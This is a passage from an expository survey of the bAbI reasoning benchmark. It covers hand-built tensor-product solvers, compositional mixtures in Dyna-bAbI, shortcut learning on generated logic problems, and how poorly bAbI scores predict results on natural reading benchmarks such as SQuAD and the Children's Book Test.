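The middle part, mᵀm, is the inner product of Mary's vector with itself, which is 1, so the product reduces to the matrix for "the football belongs to the garden". If the second sentence had been about John, the middle part would have been the inner product of Mary's vector and John's, which is close to 0, so the whole product would have been close to 0 too.

For example, let m = (1, 0, 0) stand for Mary, f = (0, 1, 0) for the football and g = (0, 0, 1) for the garden. In each matrix, the rows are things and the columns are what they belong to. The matrix f mᵀ has a 1 in the football row and the Mary column, and m gᵀ has a 1 in the Mary row and the garden column, with zeros elsewhere in both. Multiplying f mᵀ by m gᵀ matches the Mary column of the first with the Mary row of the second, so the product has a single 1, in the football row and the garden column.

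The system often needs only lookups. Here are the lines about Mary and the football from Lee and colleagues' sample story, with what the system stores for each (k is the kitchen).

| Sentence | Stored as |
|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | m kᵀ |
| Mary got the football there. | f mᵀ |
| Mary travelled to the garden. | m gᵀ |
| Mary dropped the football. | f gᵀ |
| Mary journeyed to the kitchen. | m kᵀ |

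If the question "Where is the football?" comes after the third line, the system multiplies every stored matrix by fᵀ and keeps the latest result whose length is about 1. That result represents Mary. Because Mary is a person, the system repeats the search with mᵀ, finds the garden and answers "garden". When Mary drops the football, the system does the multiplication above and stores the result, f gᵀ. After the fifth line, the latest match for the football is the garden itself, so the answer is still "garden" although Mary is now in the kitchen.

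*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) sets out the logic behind this method, which needs two rules. Transitivity means that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Persistence means that what is at a place at one moment is still there at the next, unless something cancels it. These rules are enough to answer a task 3 question, such as where an apple was before the kitchen. Suppose John picks up the apple, goes to the office and then the kitchen, and drops it. Persistence keeps the apple with John as he moves, and transitivity puts it in the office and then in the kitchen, so the answer is the office.

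### What the vector solution shows about bAbI

Lee and colleagues found that most of the 20 tasks reduce to transitive inference. Yes/no questions, lists and counting change only the form of the answer, while conjunction and coreference change only the form of the sentences. In the coreference task, a pronoun always refers to whoever the previous sentence mentioned. The deduction task links "Jessica is a mouse" to "Mice are afraid of cats". Even the motivation task fits, because joining "Sumit is bored" to "Sumit journeyed to the garden" gives "bored people go to the garden".

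The exceptions were positional reasoning and path finding, which involve several relations at once. Lee and colleagues gave each compass direction its own matrix, with north as the inverse of south. If the garden is south of the office and the office is south of the bedroom, then g = S o and o = S b, where S is the matrix for south and g, o and b are the garden, office and bedroom. Substituting gives g = S S b, and inverting both steps gives b = N N g, so the way from the garden to the bedroom is "north, north". For positional reasoning, they needed matrices that have the same effect whether applied once or twice, because an object below something that is below the square is also below the square.

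The system answered every test question correctly on 18 tasks, including positional reasoning and path finding, which the best memory network of 2015 had failed. It scored 99.8 percent on three-argument relations and 99.5 percent on basic induction. Errors in the answer key account for the two answers in a thousand it missed on three-argument relations, and Yang and colleagues' later count agrees. An ordinary parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, handled every sentence correctly because the vocabulary is small and the grammar simple.

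This is weak evidence about how well machines can reason, since the researchers supplied the rules, but it is good evidence about the benchmark. If one operation is enough for most of the tasks, a system that passes them all hasn't necessarily shown anything near 20 skills. Lee and colleagues warned that it "could be dangerous" to judge networks by bAbI alone. They also suggested that memory networks struggled with positional reasoning and path finding because those tasks need several relations, so a harder benchmark should have more tasks of that kind.

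*Using NLU in Context for Question Answering* (Ball, 2017) used a similar approach, with a company's language software that matches hand-defined patterns of meaning and is not trained on the answers. The software passed all nine tasks Ball tried, scoring 100 percent on eight and 99.5 percent on three-argument relations, where he disputed the answer key. For counting, he had to add only four words to the vocabulary.

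Weston and colleagues' objection to hand-written rules applies to both systems, since neither learned to solve the tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark, but it means that what a pass shows depends on how much of the solution came from the examples and how much from the designers. The score doesn't record this, and it is a matter of degree. The 2018 network in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, for instance, learns to store facts as products of vectors, but its designers chose that form of storage. The tasks are also still simple, even for a system that learns from examples. One that discovers a transitive rule from 10,000 examples has learned only that rule.

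### Testing skills in new combinations

Weston and colleagues expected later tests to combine the skills that their 20 tasks check one at a time. In the original tasks, every test question comes from the same script as the training questions, so a system never has to use a skill outside the setting where it learned it. Mixing the scripts would test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that each appeared separately in training. A shortcut that relies on patterns in one script should fail on such a test.

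Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Dyna-bAbI*, built mixtures of bAbI tasks by rewriting the bAbI generator so that a settings file controls which events, sentence forms and question types a story can contain. In Task 2, people move, pick things up and drop them, but there are no pronouns, while Task 11 has pronouns but people only move. A mixture of the two can contain "Bill picked up the milk. Following that he went to the bedroom", with a question about where the milk is. Someone who has learned both skills should find this easy.

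They made mixtures of two tasks (2 and 11), seven tasks (those two plus 1, 3, 5, 12 and 13) and twelve tasks (those seven plus 6 to 10). Three of the four kinds of dataset below are for training.

| Dataset | Contents | Questions, 7 tasks | Questions, 12 tasks | Supporting facts per question (7 / 12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*concat*) | The standard bAbI training data, 9,000 questions per task | 63,000 | 108,000 | 1.68 / 1.42 |
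| Extra questions (*inject*) | The same stories, with every possible "where is" question about people and objects added | 190,158 | 368,831 | 1.42 / 1.28 |
| Varied (*diverse*) | New stories, chosen so that questions with few and many supporting facts are about equally common | 17,000 | 24,772 | 2.17 / 2.45 |
| Mixture (*mix*), for testing | Any combination of the elements | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2.50 / 3.70 |

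Even in the varied training data, pronouns and other complex sentence forms appear only with movement, so their combinations with anything else are new to the system.

Tamari and colleagues tested three networks without pretraining, EntNet, STM and BiDAF, and two pretrained Transformers, RoBERTa and T5. EntNet and STM were built for bAbI and had the best results on it at the time, while BiDAF was a general question-answering network. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on the original data.

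| Test | EntNet | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test questions, 2 tasks | 98.95 | 99.85 | 100 | 100 | 99.85 |
| Mixture of 2 tasks | 72.0 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Original test questions, 7 tasks | 96.8 | 99.4 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.8 |
| Mixture of 7 tasks | 22.2 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 57.7 | 49.57 |
| Original test questions, 12 tasks | 96.19 | 99.34 | n/a | n/a | 99.54 |
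| Mixture of 12 tasks | 31.97 | 35.65 | n/a | n/a | 67.4 |

Every system passes the original tests, and all but EntNet score above 99 percent on the seven-task version. On the seven-task mixture, none scores above 58 percent. The systems without pretraining lose 69 to 75 points, and the two pretrained ones lose 42 and 50. (T5's score of 62.66 percent in Tamari and colleagues' 2021 preprint is out of date.) STM had the best results on the original tasks, yet it failed to combine even object tracking with pronouns, and it scored lower on that mixture than the older EntNet. The mixtures therefore separate systems that score about the same on the original tests, and they rank them much as a natural reading test does, as the next section describes.

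Part of the drop comes from information that the training data lacked. In the original tasks, stories about giving never come with questions about where the giver or the receiver is. The mixtures include such questions, and answering them requires inferring that two people are in the same place when one hands the other something. On seven-task questions with two supporting facts, T5 got 71.8 percent when no giving was involved and 5.05 percent when it was. It is debatable whether this is a failure to recombine skills or a gap in the training data. But giving accounts for only 567 of the 3,000 questions, and leaving them out would raise T5's score from about 50 to about 58 percent. Questions with three supporting facts and no giving were also hard, with T5 scoring 44.3 percent and RoBERTa 47.2 percent.

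Tamari and colleagues also checked whether the mixtures were too hard for T5. After the usual training, they gave it a small number of mixed examples, separate from the test questions. With 500 per question type, its accuracy rose above 90 percent on both the seven-task and twelve-task mixtures. T5 could therefore learn the combinations, but the original data had taught it something narrower that worked just as well on the original test.

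### Varied examples and extra examples

Tamari and colleagues compared two ways of adding training data to address this problem. The table shows T5's accuracy in percent on the mixtures after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Mixture of 7 tasks | Mixture of 12 tasks | Mixture of 12 tasks, questions with 3 or more supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.57 | 67.4 | n/a |
| Extra questions | 71.57 | 72.2 | 67.67 |
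| Varied | 95.8 | 84.82 | 81.24 |

T5 did far better when trained on the varied data, passing the 95 percent mark on the seven-task mixture. For those seven tasks, the varied data has about a quarter as many questions as the original data and an eleventh as many as the set with extra questions. Tamari and colleagues described the gain from extra questions as marginal, which is fair for twelve tasks (about 5 points) but not for seven (22 points). Most of the added questions need only one or two supporting facts, so a system can answer them without learning longer chains.

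Even with enriched data, accuracy on the twelve-task mixture stayed well below a pass. Tamari and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy on complex combinations was below 70 percent. Their detailed results show 81 percent for the varied data on questions with three or more supporting facts, so the lower figure must refer to a harder subset of those questions or to the model trained on extra questions. A drawback of the varied data was that T5 trained on it got only 78 percent of the questions with three or more supporting facts right on the original seven tasks, mostly because the stories in the original task 3 average 52 sentences and the varied stories have 20.

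The system's remaining mistakes seem to come from shortcuts. Tamari and colleagues took the 446 yes/no questions in the twelve-task mixture that had the answer "yes", such as "Is John in the kitchen?", and rephrased each as a "where" question about the same fact.

| | "Where" version right | "Where" version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no version right | 209 | 4 |
| Yes/no version wrong | 145 | 88 |

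T5 answered 79 percent of the "where" versions correctly but only 48 percent of the yes/no versions. In 145 cases it correctly said where a person was but failed to confirm it when asked yes or no. A reader who kept track of where everyone was would not make this mistake. The researchers concluded that what T5 takes from a story depends heavily on the question and its wording.

One group of questions brought T5's accuracy close to zero. In one story, John is either in the bedroom or the kitchen. He later drops a football, Daniel is then either in the school or the bedroom, and Daniel picks the football up. The two must be in the same place, so John is in the bedroom, the only place possible for both. Asked "Is John in the bedroom?", T5 always answers "maybe", which is typically the right answer in the original task 10 when a sentence with "either" mentions the person. On these new questions,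 guessing between yes and no would score higher.

### The same logic problems, sampled differently

A critic can still object that Dyna-bAbI's mixtures contain things the training data never covered, such as where people are when one hands something to the other. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this objection by using training and test problems that follow the same rules, use the same words, and differ only in how often each kind of problem comes up.

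Each problem gives facts, rules and a query, and the system has to say whether the query follows. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". Then E and F follow, but D does not, because nothing establishes A. The letters stand for adjectives such as "happy", whose meanings don't matter to the problem, and the wording follows a fixed template, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The depth, which is the number of steps needed to reach the answer, ranges from 0 to 6.

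Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. Rule-priority sampling picks facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. Label-priority sampling first decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules consistent with them. Either method can produce every possible problem. They trained BERT on problems from one method, with 80,000 generated at each depth, and tested it on problems from both. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50.

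| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
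| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT reaches bAbI's 95 percent pass mark at every depth when the training and test problems are sampled the same way. On problems sampled the other way, the model trained on rule-priority data passes up to depth 3 but is little better than guessing at depth 6, and the model trained on label-priority data fails from depth 1. Training on both kinds seemed to solve this, but accuracy fell again when label-priority sampling was changed slightly to allow more alternative proofs. None of these changes would affect the accuracy of a system that applied the rules of logic.

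BERT is large enough to solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer carries out one step of deduction, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. Training on sampled problems did not produce parameters that solve them all.

Zhang and colleagues start their explanation with the number of rules. An added rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-priority data, "true" was clearly the more common answer in problems with more than 40 rules. A network can therefore score better than chance by judging how long the problem is. The colour-counting shortcut in bAbI was an accident that new stories removed, but this regularity follows from logic itself, so almost any natural way of sampling problems will contain it. Balancing the data could remove this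 cue, but Zhang and colleagues argued that there are countless others and that removing them all at once is not feasible.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured some of these cues. In their rule-priority data, the correct answer had a correlation of 0.277 with the number of rules and 0.431 with the number of times the query's word appeared (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They then added near-copies of the problems with the opposite answer, for instance by removing a rule to break the proof and adding another to keep the count nearly the same. In the combined data, the correlations fell to 0.019 and 0.078.

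Balancing the data this way was not enough to make a Transformer generalise. Small models trained on rule-priority problems were tested on label-priority ones of the same size and depth. Balanced data raised accuracy by about 7 points on average when the models also learned to write out each step of the deduction alongside the direct answer. Without the written steps, the effect was −0.6 points with a margin of 7.8, indistinguishable from zero. Learning to write the steps raised accuracy by about 19 points by itself. A model that practises the steps has less room for a shortcut, because it is trained on how to reach an answer as well as on the answer itself.

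In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small models were also nearly perfect, averaged over ten seeds, on generated problems like those they had trained on, but did much worse when the structure of the problems changed. Training on written-out reasoning almost always helped there too. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that Transformers can learn a general method for working out whether two points in a network are connected, but only from the right data. In all these experiments, the test questions that exposed a shortcut came from a different distribution than the training questions, whereas bAbI's own test questions always come from the same distribution as its training questions.

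### How shortcuts weaken the evidence: an illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a shortcut can reduce the value of a pass. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that before the test, a system is equally likely to have the skill or to lack it, and that a system with the skill passes 95 percent of the time. Let q be the chance that a system without the skill passes anyway. Then

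P(skill | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.95 / (0.95 + q)

| Chance that a system without the skill passes (q) | Probability of the skill after a pass | Probability of the skill after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

If only 5 percent of systems without the skill pass, a pass raises the probability that a system has the skill from 50 to 95 percent. If 60 percent of them pass, a pass raises it only to about 61 percent. A fail is still informative in that case, because it lowers the probability from 50 to 11 percent. This supports Weston and colleagues' decision to give failures more weight than passes.

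A further test can recover much of the lost evidence if the shortcut doesn't work on it. Suppose 95 percent of systems with the skill pass the original task, and 95 percent pass a mixture. Among systems without the skill, 60 percent pass the original task (q) and 10 percent pass the mixture. If the two results are independent within each group and the odds were even before testing, the odds that a system passing both has the skill are (0.95 / 0.60) × (0.95 / 0.10), or about 15 to 1, which is a probability of 94 percent.

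## Does a high score on toy tasks predict a high score on natural text?

Scores on the original bAbI tasks are a poor guide to how well a system answers questions about ordinary text. Researchers have trained the same system designs on both and found almost no relationship between the two sets of scores for most of the tasks. "Towards AI-Complete Question Answering", the paper that introduced bAbI, doesn't claim that passing a task predicts success on ordinary text. It claims that failing one is a bad sign, but gives too little support for this.

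### The prerequisite argument

Weston and colleagues postulated that doing well on all 20 tasks is a prerequisite for any system that aims at full text understanding. They did not test this on real text. Written out step by step, their reasoning is:

1. Each task tests one skill, such as connecting two facts.
2. Some real text cannot be understood without that skill.
3. A learner that fails the task cannot acquire the skill.
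4. So the learner will fail on real text that needs the skill.

A system that lacks a skill necessary for reading can't read well, but one that has the skill may still read badly, because reading needs many other skills too.

The claim is about learners, meaning designs together with a way of training them. A network trained on bAbI has seen fewer than 200 different words, so it is not expected to be able to read a newspaper. The prediction is that a design that cannot learn to connect two facts about Mary and a football will also struggle with that kind of question after training on real text. Testing this means training each design twice, once on the toy tasks and once on natural text.

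The shortcuts described in the previous section make a pass weaker evidence that a model has the skill a task is meant to test. A model may also have the skill and still fail, because the task demands something else as well. The original memory network, for example, could work out where people were but failed the yes/no questions because of its scoring function.

### Micro-worlds

Doubts about generalising from toy tasks are older than bAbI. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) wrote that many approaches based on synthetic data had failed to transfer to real environments, because closed worlds miss the complexity, richness and noise of natural language. They cited Terry Winograd's 1972 work on SHRDLU, a program that discussed and moved coloured blocks in a simulated scene. bAbI's positional reasoning task tests one of SHRDLU's abilities. The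 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised such "micro-worlds" in the 1970s. He argued that researchers cannot enlarge and combine them to reproduce the everyday world, because even simple everyday situations depend on a background of practical understanding that micro-worlds leave out.

Weston and colleagues can partly answer this objection. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's rules by hand for one scene, so nothing carried over when the scene changed. A bAbI network learns its rules from examples, and researchers can train the same design on other text, so only the ability to learn has to carry over. Hermann and colleagues accepted something like this argument, since they found neural networks' results on synthetic stories promising and built on them.

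### How much real text needs the skills

Hermann and colleagues' test shows how hard it is to check step 2. They took news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose websites print a few summary points with each article, and turned each point into a question by removing a name. They replaced every name with a numbered marker so that a system could not answer from general knowledge. This gave about 380,000 training questions for CNN alone. They believed that most of the questions required information from several sentences of the article.

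*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* also sorts the 100 CNN questions it checked by hand according to what answering them requires. The table includes how many of them a classifier with hand-designed features and a neural network each answered correctly.

| What the question involves | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
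| Nearly the same words in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clues, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors in linking names and pronouns | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Only two questions in the sample required combining several sentences, so a system that could not do this would lose about two points on this test. The sample is small, but the true share of such questions is unlikely to be above about 7 percent. The CNN test also requires little of the coreference skill that some bAbI tasks test, because software had already matched names and pronouns before any system read the article. Most of the difference between the two systems comes from paraphrases, which bAbI hardly tests.

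Other natural tests need more reasoning. For example, more than half the questions in MCTest require information from several sentences. Step 2 is therefore true of some real text but nearly irrelevant to some popular benchmarks. A learner that fails bAbI but does well on CNN is not a counterexample to the argument, because it may never have needed the missing skill on CNN.

### Does failing with 1,000 examples show that a skill is missing?

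A natural benchmark designed to require the skill, such as HotpotQA, is a better test of the argument. Crowd workers wrote its questions about Wikipedia passages, and the questions are meant to require facts from more than one place. Liu and colleagues also trained the 20 systems from their bAbI experiment on HotpotQA and SQuAD. The table gives the accuracy of seven of these systems in percent. The last three use pretraining.

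| Approach | SQuAD, all training data | SQuAD, 1,000 examples | HotpotQA | bAbI two supporting facts, 900 examples | bAbI three supporting facts, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.4 | 8.0 | 50.9 | 42 | 100 |
| BiDAF++ | 69.5 | 18.6 | 53.9 | 100 | 100 |
| QANet | 72.4 | 7.2 | 54.2 | 42 | 45.3 |
| MnemonicReader | 73.0 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 44 | 57.8 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 87.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 39 | 100 |
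| SpanBERT (large) | 88.7 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 38 | 34.3 |
| ALBERT (largest) | 89.1 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 100 | 100 |

With 900 training examples, RoBERTa failed badly on the two-supporting-facts task, while BiDAF++ answered every question correctly. RoBERTa also scored 100 percent with 9,000 examples, so it could learn the skill. Its earlier failure might still have meant that it learns slowly, which Weston and colleagues wanted the 1,000-question limit to reveal. But with 1,000 examples from SQuAD, RoBERTa answered 62.6 percent of the questions correctly and BiDAF++ only 18.6 percent. RoBERTa probably learned faster on SQuAD's Wikipedia text than on the toy stories because pretraining had already taught it much of what SQuAD requires.

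Failures with 9,000 training examples are not much more informative about performance on natural text. MnemonicReader still failed the three-supporting-facts task at that size, yet it had the best SQuAD score of the ten approaches without pretraining. SpanBERT failed too, but came second of all 20 approaches on both SQuAD and HotpotQA.

SpanBERT looks like a counterexample to the whole argument, but the argument can be defended in two ways. One is that systems may be able to answer many HotpotQA questions without combining facts. The other is that SpanBERT's training on bAbI went wrong. It failed even the single-fact task, and a model that does so well on SQuAD can certainly find a fact in a sentence. The second defence is convincing, but it considerably weakens the argument. If a failure counts only when training has gone properly, the failed-task column alone cannot show that a skill is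 missing. Researchers must first reproduce the failure with more data, other seeds and other settings.

### bAbI networks on children's books

Some researchers whose networks did well on bAbI also followed the advice to try them on real text. They often used the Children's Book Test, which Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built from Project Gutenberg's free online books and described in *The Goldilocks Principle*. Each question is a sentence with a missing word, which the system chooses from ten options. The 669,343 training questions have a vocabulary of more than 53,000 words. People need the 20 preceding sentences to guess missing names and common nouns but hardly need them for verbs and prepositions, so most later papers report results only for names and common nouns.

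Henaff and colleagues tested their entity network (EntNet), the first model to pass all 20 bAbI tasks, on natural text. The figures are accuracies in percent, and guessing would get about 10%.

| Model | Sees the question before searching the story | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model based on word counts | No | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| LSTM | No | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| EntNet, general version | No | 48.4 | 54.0 |
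| EntNet, simplified version | No | 61.6 | 58.8 |
| Memory network | Yes | 49.3 | 55.4 |
| Memory network with inferred supporting passages | Yes | 66.6 | 63.0 |
| Best rival | Yes | 73.2 | 71.4 |

The general EntNet beat the LSTM on names, but on nouns both the LSTM and a model that counts short word sequences beat it. That is a modest result for a network with a mean error of 0.5 percent on bAbI, against 36.4 percent for the LSTM.

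The simplified EntNet did much better, and what Henaff and colleagues removed to get there is revealing. In terms of the update formulas given earlier, the simplified version sets U and V to zero and makes W and φ leave their input unchanged. The update then reduces to

hⱼ ← hⱼ + gⱼ × s

where hⱼ, gⱼ and s are the slot's content, its gate and the vector for the new text, as before. Each slot belongs to one of the ten candidate words and adds up the pieces of text that its gate lets in. Henaff and colleagues also removed the rescaling step that made the network forget old information. They explained that rescaling hides how often a candidate appears, and the most frequent candidate is a much better guess than a random one. So the parts of the design meant for updating a changing world, which had helped it track Mary and the football, made it worse on real stories.

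The comparison with the best rival is not quite fair to EntNet, because EntNet has to read the story without knowing the question. Among the models in the table that also read the story this way, the simplified version of EntNet scores highest on both kinds of word.

Hill and colleagues had similar trouble adapting the end-to-end memory network. The network did better when each memory held a few words around one mention of a candidate answer instead of a whole sentence. With these short memories, extra hops did not help. The biggest gain came from assuming, for each training question, that one of the passages containing the right answer was the supporting one, and training the network to prefer it to passages about other candidates. On names, this raised accuracy from 49.3 to 66.6 percent. The method resembles training on the marked supporting facts in bAbI, except that the program infers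 the marks from the answer.

The same design reached 66.8 percent on the CNN questions, slightly below the hand-designed classifier's 67.9 percent. *A Thorough Examination* describes it as a fairly simple classifier that matches very local context.

### Memory networks as language models

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested their memory network on language modelling, which is predicting the next word in a text. The usual measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, the memory network had a perplexity of 111, against 115 for an LSTM. On Text8, a sample of Wikipedia, it had a perplexity of 147, against 154 for the LSTM.

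Here the extra hops did help, lowering perplexity on Text8 from 187 with two hops to 147 with seven when the memory held 100 words. But the network seems to have used them differently than on bAbI. Some hops concentrated on the last few words and others spread their weight over the whole memory, which resembles an older kind of language model that combines recent word sequences with a record of words used earlier.

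With 10,000 training questions per task, an LSTM failed 16 bAbI tasks and the larger memory network failed three, but on real text the memory network's perplexity was only 3 to 5 percent lower. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also noted that the best language models at the time were variants of the designs they were comparing against, including very large LSTMs. A researcher choosing a language model by its bAbI score in 2015 would therefore have passed over the leading design. This does not refute the prerequisite argument, because predicting the next word may rarely require connecting facts.

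The idea behind memory networks transferred to real text better than their scores did. Hermann and colleagues' Attentive Reader weights each word of an article by how well it matches the question, and they describe it as a generalisation of the memory network, which weights whole sentences. It answered 63.0 percent of the CNN questions correctly, but only 39.4 percent when they made all the weights equal. Researchers in machine translation had developed a similar mechanism, so the credit does not belong to bAbI alone.

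### Measuring agreement between benchmarks

These cases involve a few models each, and other choices, such as the size of a memory, affect every comparison. Liu and colleagues did the same thing systematically. They defined the concurrence of two benchmarks as the similarity of the results that a fixed set of approaches gets on them. If A is the set of approaches and EVAL(a, B) is the score of approach a after training and testing on benchmark B, then

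CONCUR(B₁, B₂; A, EVAL) = CORR(P₁, P₂), with P₁ = EVAL(a, B₁) and P₂ = EVAL(a, B₂)

where a ranges over A with equal weight and CORR is a correlation. They trained each approach from the same starting point on every benchmark, so concurrence measures whether an improvement in design carries over. It does not measure whether a network trained on one benchmark can answer questions from another, which usually goes badly.

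They used two correlations. Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. Kendall's τ uses only the order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Liu and colleagues treated a τ above 0.8 as high. With twenty approaches, that means at least 171 of the 190 pairs of approaches have the same order on both benchmarks.

The 20 approaches date from 2016 to 2020. The study ran each one on 32 benchmarks with six settings per benchmark, for a total of 3,840 training runs. The score was the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key.

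Results on the six benchmarks with human-written questions mostly agreed. τ with SQuAD was 0.94 for QAMR (simple questions about who did what), 0.92 for HotpotQA, 0.87 for NewsQA, 0.84 for NaturalQuestions (real search queries) and 0.77 for DROP. The lowest τ for any pair was 0.69, between DROP and NaturalQuestions. All three pairs below 0.8 include DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers, so testing a specialised skill can lower agreement.

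The agreement between HotpotQA and SQuAD is surprising, because SQuAD questions rarely need several facts. Liu and colleagues suggest either that nearly all these benchmarks depend on working out who did what to whom, or that models that improve at this also improve at other skills. Either way, a natural benchmark named for a skill may mostly measure something else, as bAbI tasks sometimes do.

### Smaller training sets

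Liu and colleagues also trained the approaches on random subsets of SQuAD's 87,599 training examples and tested them on the same 10,000 or so questions each time. The table gives τ between each reduced version of SQuAD and three full benchmarks.

| Training examples kept | SQuAD | NewsQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 40,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
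| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Cutting the training set to 20,000 examples hardly changed how the approaches ranked. The ranking stayed mostly the same even with 1,000 examples, although scores fell sharply. FusionNet, which was not pretrained, dropped from 72.9 to 37.5 percent. A 95 percent pass mark would have shown neither the ranking nor the drop in scores, because every approach would have failed with every training set.

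The approaches ranked in much the same order when trained on 1,000 real questions as when trained on 88,000, so bAbI's small training sets are not enough to explain why its results differ from those on natural text.

### Why bAbI does not agree

On the bAbI tasks, approaches tended to score either close to 100 percent or close to chance, which leaves little variation to correlate with scores on natural text. With 9,000 examples, all the approaches except the two versions of SpanBERT scored above 99 percent on six of the 11 tasks, so those six tasks cannot rank the other 18 approaches.

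Tamari and colleagues list correlations with SQuAD between −0.4 and 0.08 for seven of the original tasks. The correlation is also near zero for the 900-example scores on the two-supporting-facts task (r = −0.07, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published results). SpanBERT's odd failures explain only part of this, since leaving out both versions of SpanBERT raises r to just 0.22. Pretraining, the biggest improvement in the set, did not raise scores on this task. The ten approaches without it averaged 71 percent and the ten with it averaged 67 percent, while on SQuAD the averages were 70 and 86 percent.

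Basic induction is an exception because, with 9,000 examples, only pretrained approaches learned it. Its correlation with SQuAD, calculated in a similar way, is about 0.68, but this comes almost entirely from the difference between approaches with and without pretraining. The task does not distinguish the best from the weakest of the pretrained models that learned it.

The same problem can affect tests built from real text. ReCoRD, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about news, leaves out every question that one strong system without pretraining could answer. As a result, all ten approaches without pretraining score between 29 and 39 percent on it, and its ranking of them has little relation to SQuAD's. Other fill-in-the-blank tests generated automatically from real text agree well with SQuAD, including the Children's Book Test (0.85 for common nouns and 0.88 for names), so automatic generation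 does not explain the poor agreement.

### Two invented benchmarks

To find out what a synthetic benchmark needs to agree with a natural one, Liu and colleagues built two of their own. For the first, FuzzySyntheticQA, a program makes a meaningless passage of 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 68,429 and picks one of them as the answer. It makes the question from up to ten words around the answer, leaving a blank in the answer's place. Then it alters the question by replacing some words with similar ones, moving words by up to three places and dropping about a fifth of them. In one example the answer is "chop", and the passage has "draftsmanship 203" nearby where the question has "286 airmanship".

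For the ten approaches without pretraining, scores on this nonsense text agreed closely with scores on SQuAD. RaSoR and BiDAF scored lowest on both, and FusionNet and MnemonicReader scored highest. The likely reason is that a system can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the part of the passage whose words resemble the question, and these approaches differed mainly in how well they did that.

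The agreement did not hold for pretrained models. The smaller BERT answered 4.5 percent of the questions correctly and the larger RoBERTa 0.5 percent, far below RaSoR's 37 percent. Liu and colleagues suspected that the meaningless passages were the cause and replaced them with real Wikipedia paragraphs, but the correlation was still negative (r = −0.49). The questions were still scrambled, and a system could still do well just by learning which words are similar, something pretraining apparently doesn't help with.

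The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, uses facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple such as (Mae C. Jemison, place of birth, Decatur). The program writes 50 related triples one after another without making proper sentences. It picks one item as the answer and turns its triple into a question with a blank. Three changes make the matching harder:

- It chooses among alternative names, so Decatur may become "The River City" and "place of birth" may become "birthplace".
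- It can reverse a relation, turning "employer" into "employee" and swapping the two sides.
- It can replace a thing with its category, for example NASA with "space agency".

This benchmark agreed with SQuAD for both groups of approaches. RaSoR scored lowest on both and the largest ALBERT highest, with 63.7 and 86.3 percent on this benchmark. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, every approach scored almost perfectly, so much of the difficulty lies in recognising one thing under two names. Pretrained models plausibly have an advantage at this because their training text contained many of the names, categories and relations.

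This fits the researchers' findings on the CNN questions, where paraphrases were the largest group and separated the stronger system from the weaker one. bAbI gives a system almost no practice with paraphrase, since a verb has only a few synonyms and a football is always called "football". Weston and colleagues kept the language simple so that a failure would point to the reasoning, but this also removed most of what made one approach better than another on the reading tests of the time.

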